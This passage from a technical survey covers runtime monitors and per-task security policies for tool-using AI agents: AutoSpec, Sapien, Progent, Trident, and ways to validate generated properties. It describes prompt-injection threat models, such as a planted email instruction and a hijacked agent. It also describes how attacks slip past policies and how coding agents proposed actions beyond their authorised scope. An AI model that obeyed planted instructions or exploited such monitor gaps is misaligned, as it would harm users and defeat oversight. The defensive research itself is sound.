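3. The system turns these tests into candidate edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a separate rule. Some candidates combine several edits, because a change that catches a missed run often causes new false alarms.
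4. The system scores every candidate on all the labelled runs, mainly by F1. Ties go to the candidate whose alarms are more often correct, then to the one with fewer remaining counterexamples, then to the one with fewer rules. If the best candidate beats the current rules, it replaces them and a new round begins. Otherwise, the process stops.

The first round adds an exception for package managers. In the second, the counterexample is an unsafe run that sent out credentials through a separate process, which the test for network calls did not detect. The solver picks out "reads credentials" and "contacts an external host", and the system adds a rule that combines them. The revised rules flag an event if

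(network call ∧ ¬package manager) ∨ (reads credentials ∧ external host).

This loop applies counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a general method for constructing programs. The logic solver matters because there are too many possible edits to try them all. Ma and colleagues compared the solver-based version with a heuristic one that ranks tests by simple coverage statistics, and with a language model that classified each run after seeing ten labelled examples. They used 291 runs, 191 in which an agent executed Python code and 100 in which a simulated robot did household tasks.

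| Method | F1, code | F1, household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules, unrevised | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| Heuristic search | 0.480 | 0.667 |
| Language model as classifier | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0.933 |

The expert rules for code missed one unsafe run but raised 31 false alarms, while those for the household robot raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. With AutoSpec, the code rules raised two false alarms and missed no unsafe runs, and the household rules raised four false alarms and missed three unsafe runs.

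The paper's headline claim of up to 4.8 times the F1 of heuristic search comes from the runs that the systems used to revise their rules. In the table, which Ma and colleagues describe as showing results on held-out runs, the ratio is about 2.0 for code and 1.4 for the robot. Some of these figures may still be too favourable, because the household results cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, which leaves no unsafe runs for the revision.

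A separate test on unseen tasks is better evidence. The system revised its rules using 70% of the tasks, then scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robot on the other 30%. For the robot, one in five alarms was false, and the rules missed one in nine unsafe runs. The code score may be inflated. GPT-5.1-Codex generated the safe runs from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security tests that the rules are built from, which probably made safe and unsafe runs easier to tell apart.

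The revised rules are at least easy to inspect. Ten practitioners compared them with the language model's explanations, preferring the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and rating the other 19 as ties. The largest difference was in how easily they thought they could modify each system. For example, a manager could reject an unwanted exception before it took effect, which would be much harder with a classifier.

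AutoSpec depends on experts mainly for its library of tests. In one experiment, it started from a rule that never matched anything and still reached 0.980 on the code runs it learned from. But no edit can repair a rule if the library has no test that distinguishes the counterexamples. Without a test that compares order numbers, for instance, AutoSpec could not learn that a verification covers only its own order. Ma and colleagues suggest using the counterexamples left at the end to identify missing tests.

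### What a temporal version would need

Each AutoSpec rule examines one event at a time. Unless a test includes some history, the rules must give the same verdict on (verify, refund) and (refund, verify), because the two runs contain the same events. The credentials example already has this problem. Ma and colleagues require both tests to be true of the same event, but they also state that in their example the two are true at different steps. The rule that fits such a case is

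G(external host → ¬O reads credentials),

which forbids contacting an external host once the agent has read credentials. The experiments could reveal little about rules of this kind, since the code runs had an average of only 1.4 events.

Ma and colleagues leave temporal operators to future work and argue that the same loop would handle them. This is plausible for the loop, which needs only a verdict from each candidate rule on each labelled run, but the library of tests would have to grow. The simplest extension is to add tests about earlier events, such as "a verification has already occurred". AutoSpec could then learn to flag a refund for which this test is false, and the rule would still apply to one event at a time.

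The number of such tests grows quickly. From 20 basic tests, a program can form 20 of the type "p has occurred" and 380 of the type "p has not occurred since the last q", where p and q differ. The rule that each refund needs a fresh verification uses one of the 380.

The system would also need edits that change the order a rule requires. Suppose the shop starts with G(refund → Y verify), which demands a verification at the step immediately before each refund. Two labelled runs could lead to these revisions:

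| Run | Person's label | Fault in the current rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (verify, lookup, refund) | safe | too strong | G(refund → O verify) |
| (verify, refund, refund) | unsafe | too weak | G(refund → Y(¬refund S verify)) |

The first label allows more than one first revision. G(refund → Y(verify ∨ lookup)) also accepts the run, but it would let an agent look up an order and refund it immediately. To choose between the two revisions, the system needs a verdict on (lookup, refund). This is the same difficulty as in learning from a small sample, but a revising system can ask for more verdicts. A search like DICE's could generate a run that some candidate rules accept and others reject, and a person could then decide whether the run is acceptable. Asking a person would avoid DICE's assumption that anything that runs without an error is allowed.

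People would also have to give more precise labels. An "unsafe" label on a whole run doesn't show which steps were in the wrong order, and the number of possible pairs grows from 10 in a run of 5 steps to 435 in a run of 30. Many agents already ask a person to approve or reject doubtful tool calls, and Ma and colleagues propose using these decisions as labels. A rejected refund would show where the violation occurred, and the system could look for its cause among the earlier steps. If the agent omits a confirmation, the person has no call to reject and can label the violation only at the end of the run.

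## Writing new properties for each task

The rules that miners infer and AutoSpec revises stay in force from one run to the next. That suits an agent with a single job, such as paying refunds, but not a general-purpose agent that may answer email, edit files and pay bills in one day. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool for sending money. An agent asked to refund whoever paid the user last week has to call this tool, but if the user had asked only for a summary of the inbox, the same call would be theft. A fixed policy that forbids the tool makes the refund impossible, and one that allows it leaves the user's money exposed while the agent summarizes the inbox.

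Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, proposed that a language model write a new policy for each request and that ordinary code enforce it. They tested this on 20 email and file tasks with a system called Conseca. A fixed policy that forbade every change to files or mail let the agent complete none of the tasks. A policy that forbade only deletions let it complete 12.2 on average, but didn't stop it from obeying an instruction planted in an email. With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 tasks, compared with 14.0 with no policy, and the planted instruction failed except where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. The tasks were synthetic and there was only one planted email, so the test illustrates the approach but doesn't reliably measure how well it works.

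### How Sapien writes and enforces a policy

Sapien applies the same idea with a richer policy language. It works in five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model called the generator receives the user's prompt and the documentation of the tools. It drafts a policy and a rationale for it.
2. In a separate call, the model criticises the draft against a checklist, which asks for instance whether the syntax is valid and whether the policy permits the read-only tools the task needs. It then writes the final version.
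3. Ordinary code compiles the policy into an automaton.
4. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the automaton determines whether the policy permits it at that point. If so, the call goes ahead and the engine stores its result for later checks.
5. If not, the agent receives an explanation that identifies the failed condition, and it can try another call. The agent also has the policy in its context from the start.

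The generator receives nothing from the inbox, the web or the result of any tool call, so an attacker can't get it to write a wider policy by planting a sentence in an email. Tiffany and colleagues compare this to a conventional program that reads its trusted command-line arguments, gives up every privilege it won't need, and only then opens outside data. Even without an attack, they expect the generator to make fewer mistakes than the agent, because its job is short and well defined, while the agent can drift off course over dozens of steps. Isolation doesn't prevent misunderstandings, though, and in their experiments the same model wrote the policy and ran the agent.

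A policy is a regular expression, a pattern that describes sequences. Here the sequences consist of tool calls. The language has these elements:

- `a . b` means a and then b, `a + b` means either one, and `a*` means a any number of times.
- The shuffle `a || b` means both, with their steps interleaved in any way. Without it, a policy for five independent calls would have to list 120 possible orders.
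- `a@x` stores the arguments and result of a call under the name x.
- `PREDICATE(p)` accepts an argument only if p returns true. The generator writes p as a short Python function, which can use the stored values.
- `defer(g)` leaves a part of the policy open until the agent has read the data that it depends on.
- `verify_with_ai`, inside a predicate, puts one narrow yes-or-no question to a language model, such as whether an outgoing email faithfully summarises a certain document.

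### A policy for one refund

Suppose a member of the shop's staff types "Refund order 17 in full if the customer is entitled to it, and send a confirmation." A suitable policy would be:

```
lookup(order=17)@found . verify(order=17)@check
  . refund(order=17, amount=PREDICATE(right_amount))
  . confirm(order=17)

def right_amount(amount):
    return check.result == "approved" and amount == found.result.price
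```

The automaton has five states, numbered here by how many of the four calls are complete. The engine permits a call only if it extends the run so far into the beginning of some run that matches the whole expression. A denied call leaves the state unchanged. Here is what happens when an error-prone agent handles an order that cost $30:

| Proposed call | State before | Decision | Reason or stored value |
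|---|---|---|---|
| lookup order 17 | 0 | allow | found: the price is $30 |
| refund order 17, $30 | 1 | deny | the next call must be `verify` |
| verify order 17 | 1 | allow | check: approved |
| refund order 18, $30 | 2 | deny | the order must be 17 |
| refund order 17, $40 | 2 | deny | the amount isn't the price |
| refund order 17, $30 | 2 | allow | |
| refund order 17, $30 | 3 | deny | only `confirm` remains |
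| confirm order 17 | 3 | allow | |

Unlike the basic refund rule, G(refund → O verify), this policy ties the verification to the right order, prevents a second payment and denies every call it doesn't mention. But it is slightly too strong, because it stops an agent from looking at the order again after verifying it. Writing `lookup*` at the right places would fix this.

Like any monitor that only blocks calls, the engine can't make the agent send the confirmation. The policy also doesn't replace the shop's standing rules. The generator reads only the prompt and the tool documentation, so if neither mentioned entitlement, it might reasonably leave out `verify`. A shop that always requires verification would have to enforce that rule separately.

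In the refund policy, each permitted call has only one possible place, but in some other policies a call can fit in more than one. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to forward an invoice and reply to a question from Bob, and both jobs start with a search of the inbox. The first search could belong to either job, so the engine keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored values. After the second search, there are still two possibilities, which differ in which search result is stored for which job. When the agent forwards the invoice, the policy requires that the email appear in the search result stored for that job. Only one possibility meets this requirement, so the engine drops the other.

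### Regular expressions compared with LTLf

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent regular expression, but some regular expressions have no equivalent formula. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that LTLf can express exactly what star-free regular expressions can. These are built with sequence, choice and complement, where the complement of an expression matches every run that the expression doesn't. They have no repetition operator, but complement can sometimes replace it. For example, "every call has an order number" can be written with repetition or as the complement of "some call lacks an order number".

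LTLf can't count in cycles. For example, no LTLf formula is equivalent to (any . any)*, which matches runs with an even number of calls. A more practical example is a rule for runs that consist only of refunds, where a supervisor must sign every second refund and may sign the others too. This is (refund . signed)*, where "refund" matches any refund, signed or not. No LTLf formula expresses this rule either, because a formula can't track whether the number of refunds so far is odd or even.

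This example depends on the overlap between the two conditions, since a signed refund satisfies both. The expression (verify . refund)* also alternates, but no call is both a verification and a refund. Each call therefore reveals its place in the cycle, and for runs with at least one call the expression is equivalent to

verify ∧ G(verify → X refund) ∧ G(refund → ¬X¬verify).

Here ¬X¬φ means that φ is true at the next step if there is one. The order of calls in the shop's refund policy also fits in LTLf. The formula below accepts the full sequence and every non-empty beginning of it:

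lookup ∧ ¬X¬(verify ∧ ¬X¬(refund ∧ ¬X¬(confirm ∧ ¬X true))).

The refund policy is much easier to read as a regular expression, but it doesn't use the extra power that regular expressions have over LTLf. It needs stored values, which neither LTLf nor plain regular expressions have.

De Giacomo and Vardi's logic LDLf combines both styles by putting regular expressions inside formulas. ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch starting at the present step matches ρ and leads to a step where φ is true, while [ρ]φ means that every stretch from the present step that matches ρ leads to such a step. LDLf is as expressive as regular expressions, and checking whether a formula can be satisfied is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTLf. If complement and intersection were added to regular expressions instead, the time needed for that check could exceed any fixed tower of exponentials.

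Sapien can express more than all these formalisms because its predicates can be arbitrary Python. For instance, a policy could add up all the refunds paid so far and compare the total with a cap. However, allowing arbitrary Python also means that no program can determine, for every pair of Sapien policies, whether they permit the same runs or whether one is stricter than the other.

### Testing the policies against a hijacked agent

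Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones involving 32 applications and more than 600 tools. They compared it with using no policy and with using an allowlist, a list of permitted tools that a model writes for each task. They used four models on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, they ran all the tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash and a random 20 with the other three.

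Agents completed almost as many tasks with the policies as without them. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, and agents under allowlists completed up to two fewer. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without a policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Allowlists did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon with most models, even though they are looser policies. An allowlist either permits a tool for the whole task, with any arguments, or blocks it, so a model writing one often withholds a sensitive tool that the task turns out to need. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to carry out an emailed to-do list. The model left the email tool off the allowlist as too risky, and the task failed because one item required a reply. Sapien could allow replies only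 to the sender.

Most studies measure security by planting malicious instructions and counting how often the agent obeys them. A low count may reflect the model's resistance to such instructions rather than a good policy. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely, and asked whether the policy permits any sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every narrow question to a language model gets the answer the attacker wants, and that any deferred part written from data the attacker controls permits everything. They trusted only the initial generator and deferred parts written from clean data.

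For each pair of a user task and an attacker's goal, the analysis had up to four stages:

1. If the policy completely forbids a tool that the goal requires, the policy has ruled the goal out.
2. If the benchmark supplies a sequence of calls that achieves the goal and the policy permits it, the attack counts as successful.
3. Otherwise, a language model that has the policy and the goal searches for a permitted sequence that works.
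4. The researchers judge any remaining cases by hand.

The table gives the share of goals that the policies ruled out. With no policy, the share is zero by definition.

| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | 20 Toolathlon tasks, allowlist | 20 Toolathlon tasks, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
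| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

The AgentDojo figures cover 949 pairs of task and goal for each model. The Toolathlon figures in the table cover only 40 pairs, so each pair changes the result by 2.5 percentage points, and the ranking of the models on Toolathlon is uncertain. The researchers ran all 212 Toolathlon pairs only with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In that run, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the allowlists ruled out 32.4%.

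The gap between the two benchmarks comes largely from the choice of attackers' goals. Many AgentDojo goals need a tool that has nothing to do with the user's task, so an allowlist blocks them easily. Toolathlon has no attackers' goals, so the researchers wrote some that misuse the task's own tools and data. These are harder to block, and conditions on arguments should help most against them. The allowlists are also a weaker baseline than Conseca, which they imitate, because Conseca's policies restrict arguments as well as tools. And they came from a single model call without the self-critique, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of Sapien's language from that of the self-critique.

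### Where the policies fail

Most of the attacks that remained possible, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of some text, such as the content of a file the agent writes. Code can't check whether a report is honest, and the analysis assumed that every language-model check on such text would fail. A real attacker wouldn't always fool those checks, so the figures may understate the protection. A single AgentDojo goal accounted for 36% of the successes on that benchmark. It only requires the agent to output a certain sentence, so it involves no tool call.

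Other failures were mistakes by the generator, which could have written a tighter policy in the same language. These mistakes accounted for 16% of the remaining attacks on Toolathlon and about 2% on AgentDojo. One policy specified which payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be. Another restricted a parameter that didn't exist, which left the real one unrestricted. A simple check against the tool documentation would have caught the second mistake. The other remaining attacks on AgentDojo used read-only tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted because the agent may need to look in places the prompt doesn't mention.

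Policies also blocked legitimate work, mostly because the generator had to guess what the data would look like. It wrote a predicate that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". A language-model check blocked an update to a "standing order" for rent because the bank had recorded it as a single payment. Some policies omitted a tool that the agent needed for reading.

Such errors matter less when there is another way to do the task. On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, denials were much rarer, but only 17 of 54 were followed by a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 runs with a denial failed. Most of these denials blocked the exact action the user had asked for, such as changing a payment.

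Sapien is also slow. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, writing a policy took an average of 148 seconds on Toolathlon, about a fifth of the total time. On AgentDojo it took 43 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, which was about two thirds of the total time. Checking a call takes less than a millisecond unless the check involves a language model. On long tasks, the policy seems to help the agent plan. In Toolathlon tasks that succeeded both with and without Sapien, the agent needed about 20% fewer steps with it.

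### When the task depends on what the agent reads

Some requests don't contain enough information to write a full policy. If a user writes "Do the tasks on my to-do list" and names a web page, the tools the agent will need depend on what the page says. Sapien's initial policy permits only reading the page and defers the rest. The generator then writes the rest from the page's text, and the engine inserts it into the policy.

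This breaks the rule that the generator reads no outside data. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the decision to the page, as if its text had been in the prompt. Their argument is convincing for a list that only the user can edit, but less so for a customer's email. An employee who writes "deal with this email" probably doesn't mean to let the customer decide which orders the shop refunds.

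*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets a model revise the whole policy during the run. The policy consists of rules that allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. The model writes the first version from the prompt. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new version based on it. A solver then checks that the new policy allows no call that the old one didn't. If the check passes, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. For the shop, changing "refund order 17, any amount" to "refund order 17, $30" would take effect at once, but adding order 18 would need approval.

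In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5% with the initial policy alone, and to 1.0% with policy updates, even though the system approved every update. These results aren't comparable with Sapien's, because here an attack could also fail if the model ignored it. Only 6% of updates widened the policy, so reviewing those by hand would have taken little work.

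AgentDojo has few tasks in which the agent's plan depends on what it reads. *Trident* (2026) introduces a benchmark where nearly all tasks are of this kind, and where the malicious text is in the same document as the legitimate request. When the researchers approved every policy update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model. The solver could detect that an update widened the policy, but not whether the user would have wanted that.

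Trident's own policy writer never reads data from the run. Before the agent starts, it selects templates that an administrator has written, such as "one payment of at most $5,000 to the account in a vendor's record". When the agent looks up a vendor in the company's records, ordinary code fills in the account number, and a number from an email can't replace it. No trusted record contains the invoice amount, so the template can only cap it. If a call falls outside the policy for the task but within the administrator's general limits, the user decides whether to allow it. On the same benchmark, between 3.4% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded when every request was approved, and none did when a simulated user rejected all requests that showed the attacker's call.

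| System | What the policy writer reads | What a rule can depend on | How the policy changes during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | the prompt, tool documentation and data that the developer trusts, such as file names | the arguments of one call | it doesn't |
| Progent | the prompt and tool documentation, and later the results of calls | the arguments of one call | a model revises it, and widening needs approval |
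| Sapien | the prompt and tool documentation, and later any source that the prompt delegates to | the order of calls, and stored arguments and results | a model writes the deferred parts |
| Trident | the prompt, tool documentation and the administrator's policy | the order and number of calls, and stored values | code fills in templates, and the user can approve more |

None of these designs solves the extreme case, a request like "Do what Jane's email says". *Trident* points out that for such a request, no policy can always separate what the user intended from what an attacker added.

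### Whether the policy matches what the user meant

The Sapien experiments measured completed tasks and excluded attacks, but not whether each policy matched the user's intention. A policy could permit one good run of each task and block every kind of bad outcome tested, yet still permit many actions that the user never wanted and no benchmark lists.

In *Environment Steering* (2026), another system with model-written policies, researchers compared each policy by hand with the task and the benchmark's requirements, but they acknowledge that some may still be too strict or too loose. Ordinary users couldn't do this check because they can't read policy code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three possible remedies: a readable summary that the user approves or narrows, pre-approved templates for common tasks, and a formal theory of what natural-language permissions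 mean. It adds that none of them is yet developed enough to give guarantees.

Vague prompts are a separate problem, because a policy can match the prompt perfectly and still permit too much. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien adds no precision to the prompt. If a user writes "handle my inbox", the policy permits nearly any action on the inbox. If two people called Bob have written, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either. The researchers didn't test vague prompts separately, and suggest that a future version could detect them and ask the user to clarify.

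The best evidence on vague requests comes from research on permission checkers, language models that approve or block a coding agent's actions one at a time. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial agents on 128 maintenance tasks. One request was to delete old files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. Across all the tasks, the agents proposed 143 actions that the key ruled out, and in 132 cases the rule they broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A policy writer working from the prompt would have had to guess those rules.

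The checkers approved most of these actions, and stronger models weren't consistently better. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits. With that sentence, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of forbidden actions, down from 67% to 92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentences, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so these results apply when a user states exactly the right limits.

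Users may not do that unprompted. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote standing rules for an agent and mostly chose "ask me". When the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests that a model draft the policy and the user edit it, and cites a system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. At that rate, a draft would get about one decision in seven wrong, and the user would have to catch the errors.

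## Testing a generated property before relying on it

Whether a model writes one standing rule or a new policy for each task, someone has to check the result before a monitor enforces it. The easiest checks need only the formula. Others need example runs, a second version of the formula, or a person's time. The easiest checks miss most of the serious errors, but it makes sense to do them first because they can catch a formula that no run could satisfy before anyone spends time reviewing it.

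### Checks that need only the formula

A parser catches formulas that break the grammar. A solver can then determine whether any run satisfies a well-formed formula and whether any run violates it. The monitor will report a violation whatever the agent does if no run satisfies the formula, and will never report one if no run violates it.

A small slip can produce a property that every run satisfies, or one that no finite run satisfies. G(refund → O refund) looks like an ordinary precedence rule with one wrong event, but every run satisfies it because O includes the present step. Some endless runs satisfy G(X lookup), "a lookup always comes next", but no finite run does, because X is false at the last step. A solver that assumes endless runs would therefore report it as satisfiable.

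These checks are weak on their own and missed most of the translation errors in Quansah and Bonnah's experiment. A slightly stronger check tests whether some run both satisfies the formula and contains the event the rule is about. It can catch G(refund → (¬refund S confirm)), which is the rule for fresh confirmations with its Y left out. This formula passes the basic check but bans all refunds.

The solver will find this only if its input includes the condition that no step is both a refund and a confirmation. Otherwise it will return a run in which one step is both. For an agent that makes one call at a time, the condition is G ¬(refund ∧ confirm), but someone has to think of adding it. Even this check can't show whether the shop wants a new confirmation for each refund or one confirmation to cover several.

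### Rules that hold because nothing happened

Recorded runs can satisfy a correct formula without testing the behavior it describes. If no customer in a batch of runs asked for a refund, every run satisfies G(refund → O verify), and would still satisfy it if any other condition replaced "O verify". The result therefore doesn't show whether the agent verifies customers. Bad grounding can cause the same problem. If agents pay some customers through a tool called `credit`, but the proposition refund covers only calls to `refund`, the monitor will pass every unverified credit.

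Engineers who use model checking have studied this problem for decades. Beer and colleagues (2001) call a pass vacuous if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything without changing the result. Nobody can try every replacement, but they showed that trying one is enough for a restricted class of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to a much broader logic that includes LTL. The test replaces a part with "false" if its truth helps satisfy the formula, and with "true" if its truth makes the formula harder to satisfy. This is the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, so if the formula still holds, that part made no difference.

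The refund rule has two parts to test. All three runs below satisfy the rule itself.

| Replacement | Stronger formula | (lookup) | (verify, refund) | (lookup, verify, refund) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "O verify" becomes false | G ¬refund | holds | fails | fails |
| "refund" becomes true | G(O verify) | fails | holds | fails |

The run (lookup) satisfies the rule vacuously because it contains no refund. The run (verify, refund) would also satisfy a rule that every conversation must begin with a verification, so it doesn't show that the rule is specifically about refunds. Only the third run depends on both parts of the rule. Beer and colleagues call such a run an interesting witness, and a batch of test runs should contain at least one for each part of the rule.

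If thousands of recorded runs contain no witness, either the situation is very rare or someone has probably defined a proposition badly. The check can therefore find a grounding error like the missing `credit` tool if the error keeps the proposition from ever becoming true. It would miss the error if some agents used `refund` and others used `credit`. It also can't show that the rule is right, because a wrong rule can have witnesses too.

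Similar faults occur in the checks that decide whether an agent has finished a step. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found 47 checks in their own catalogue of agent workflows that could pass because what they were meant to examine was absent. All 47 had passed review and shipped. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known sources, so it never examined citations to sources outside the list. These checks were ordinary programs run on an agent's output, not temporal formulas, but they can be fixed in a similar way, by requiring the item to exist before judging it.

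### Known good and bad cases

The next step is to compare a property's verdicts with known answers. *Verus-SpecGym* by Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) is the most thorough experiment of this kind, but it concerns program contracts rather than temporal logic. A contract has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each input.

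The 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. An agent reads a problem in English and writes a contract for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Such contracts don't normally run as code, so the researchers extended Verus to compile them into programs that check a particular input and output.

Each contract is tested on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and incorrect outputs. The good cases come largely from the site's official tests. Most of the bad ones come from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants devise to break each other's solutions. If the site rejects a hack as an invalid input, the precondition should reject it too. If a hack makes someone's program give a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. A problem has 234 cases on average, and a contract must classify all of them correctly.

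| Model | Accepts every good case | Also rejects every bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Each agent had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, and stronger models have come out since. The difference between the two columns is more informative than the scores. For nearly a fifth of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a contract that accepted every good case but also at least one bad one, an error that testing with good cases alone would have missed.

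Two of its contracts show how a property can be too weak. One problem is to find pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. The contract required only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another problem is to build the best rectangle, by a certain measure, from a set of sticks. The model wrote a function for comparing rectangles but never used it, so the contract accepted any rectangle.

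For the task of counting the grid points covered by a set of circles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a contract that was too strong. Its postcondition computed the count by building, sorting and merging intervals, and a mistake in this procedure made the contract reject the correct answer, 13, for a case with two circles. Opus 4.6 described the same count more simply and correctly.

Models often wrote a bad contract for a problem they could solve. Agarwal and colleagues could test this for GPT-5.3-Codex on 187 problems, and the model wrote a correct program for 153 of them. Asking the model to review its own contracts helped only partly. It approved 49 of the 191 contracts that compiled but failed a test (25.7%), and it rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test.

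A property that is too weak is usually more dangerous than one that is too strong. If a rule is too strong, it blocks a legitimate refund, somebody complains, and the shop looks at the rule. If it is too weak, the log looks the same as it would with a good rule and a well-behaved agent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a weak postcondition similarly lets a verifier certify incorrect code. Blocking an urgent action can also do serious harm, but it leaves an event to investigate.

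Temporal rules are easier to test this way in one respect, because ordinary code can evaluate an LTLf formula on any recorded run. Finding bad runs is harder, since a shop has no contestants trying to break its rules. One substitute is to alter a good run. The table starts from (lookup, confirm, refund), where confirm again means the customer agreed, and gives the verdicts under the two readings of "confirm before each refund". The shared reading is G(refund → O confirm), and the fresh one is G(refund → Y(¬refund S confirm)).

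| Change | Altered run | Shared reading | Fresh reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the confirmation | lookup, refund | rejects | rejects |
| move it after the refund | lookup, refund, confirm | rejects | rejects |
| repeat the refund | lookup, confirm, refund, refund | accepts | rejects |
| refund a different order | lookup, confirm, refund | accepts | accepts |
| remove the lookup | confirm, refund | accepts | accepts |

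Both formulas accept the last two runs. The last one is harmless, but the one before it includes a payment for an order the customer never discussed. The formulas can't rule this out because they don't refer to order numbers. A program can generate such runs automatically, but someone who knows the shop's policy has to decide which are bad.

It also matters whether the test cases are new. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the first few dozen cases of each kind reveal most of the failures that their full set reveals, so more cases of the same kinds would add little. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged outputs, but those same outputs had guided the repairs. When they stopped changing the checks and damaged the outputs in new ways, 23.3% got through.

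### Comparing independent versions

Without labelled runs, a tool can still check whether several versions of a property disagree. Asking a model for the same property repeatedly can produce these versions, since models often give different answers to the same request. In three attempts at each Codeforces problem, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote at least one correct contract for 75.6% of the problems, but all three were correct for only 34.8%.

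*The Power of Reframing* (2026) presents LLMon, a tool that uses this method for temporal rules. A language model rephrases the user's description in several ways and writes monitor code for each version. The tool then searches for traces on which the versions give different verdicts and describes the differences in words so the user can choose.

For the two readings of "confirm before each refund", the shortest such trace is (confirm, refund, refund):

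| Step | Event | O confirm | ¬refund S confirm | Y(¬refund S confirm) | Shared reading | Fresh reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | confirm | true | true | false | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2 | refund | true | false | true | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3 | refund | true | false | false | satisfied | **violated** |

At step 2, the first refund makes "no refund since the confirmation" false. Y carries this value forward to step 3, where the fresh reading rejects the second refund. The shop's manager doesn't have to follow this logic to say whether an agent may pay two refunds after the customer has agreed once, and either answer eliminates one formula.

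Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should evaluate the property. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled asked GPT-4 to define the operators that refer to earlier steps, and some of its definitions were wrong. Newer models may well do better, but a short program can apply the definitions exactly.

When there are many candidate formulas, the choice of traces affects how many questions the user must answer. An older tool, LTLTalk, takes the two most likely formulas and finds a trace that only one of them accepts, so choosing among n candidates can take n − 1 questions. ARTEMIS, the system in *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), looks for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates accept, so either answer eliminates about half. In the paper's autopilot example, three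 questions are enough to choose among nine candidates. ARTEMIS also splits a requirement into parts and asks about one part at a time, which keeps the traces simple.

The test used 218 real requirements, including ones for a medical ventilator and an autopilot. Each requirement needed at most 11 questions with ARTEMIS and at most 93 with LTLTalk. However, a program simulated the users, answering each question according to an expert's formula and never making a mistake. A single wrong answer can eliminate the correct formula. If a real person answered each question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 11 right would be about 57%.

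The method also can't select a formula that isn't among the candidates. For 31 of the 218 requirements, Gemini 2.5 Flash made up to 1,000 attempts without producing a formula that the experts considered plausible. The researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates before comparing the two tools. Without those formulas, a user could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong one. For the same reason, comparing the two readings of the refund rule would never reveal that both ignore order numbers.

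### When two agents formalise the same text

Comparison is most useful when the versions are independent. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested how often two language-model agents agree when they formalise the same text separately. This study, too, is about program contracts. The texts were 96 sets of clinical-trial eligibility criteria, with numerical limits on things like age and body mass index. One agent wrote the criteria as a logical condition in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The other wrote a program to decide who was eligible, working only from the text and the names and types of the first agent's variables. The verifier then checked whether the program and the condition agreed for every possible patient.

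| Writes the condition | Writes the program | Agree | One missed criteria | Contradict each other |
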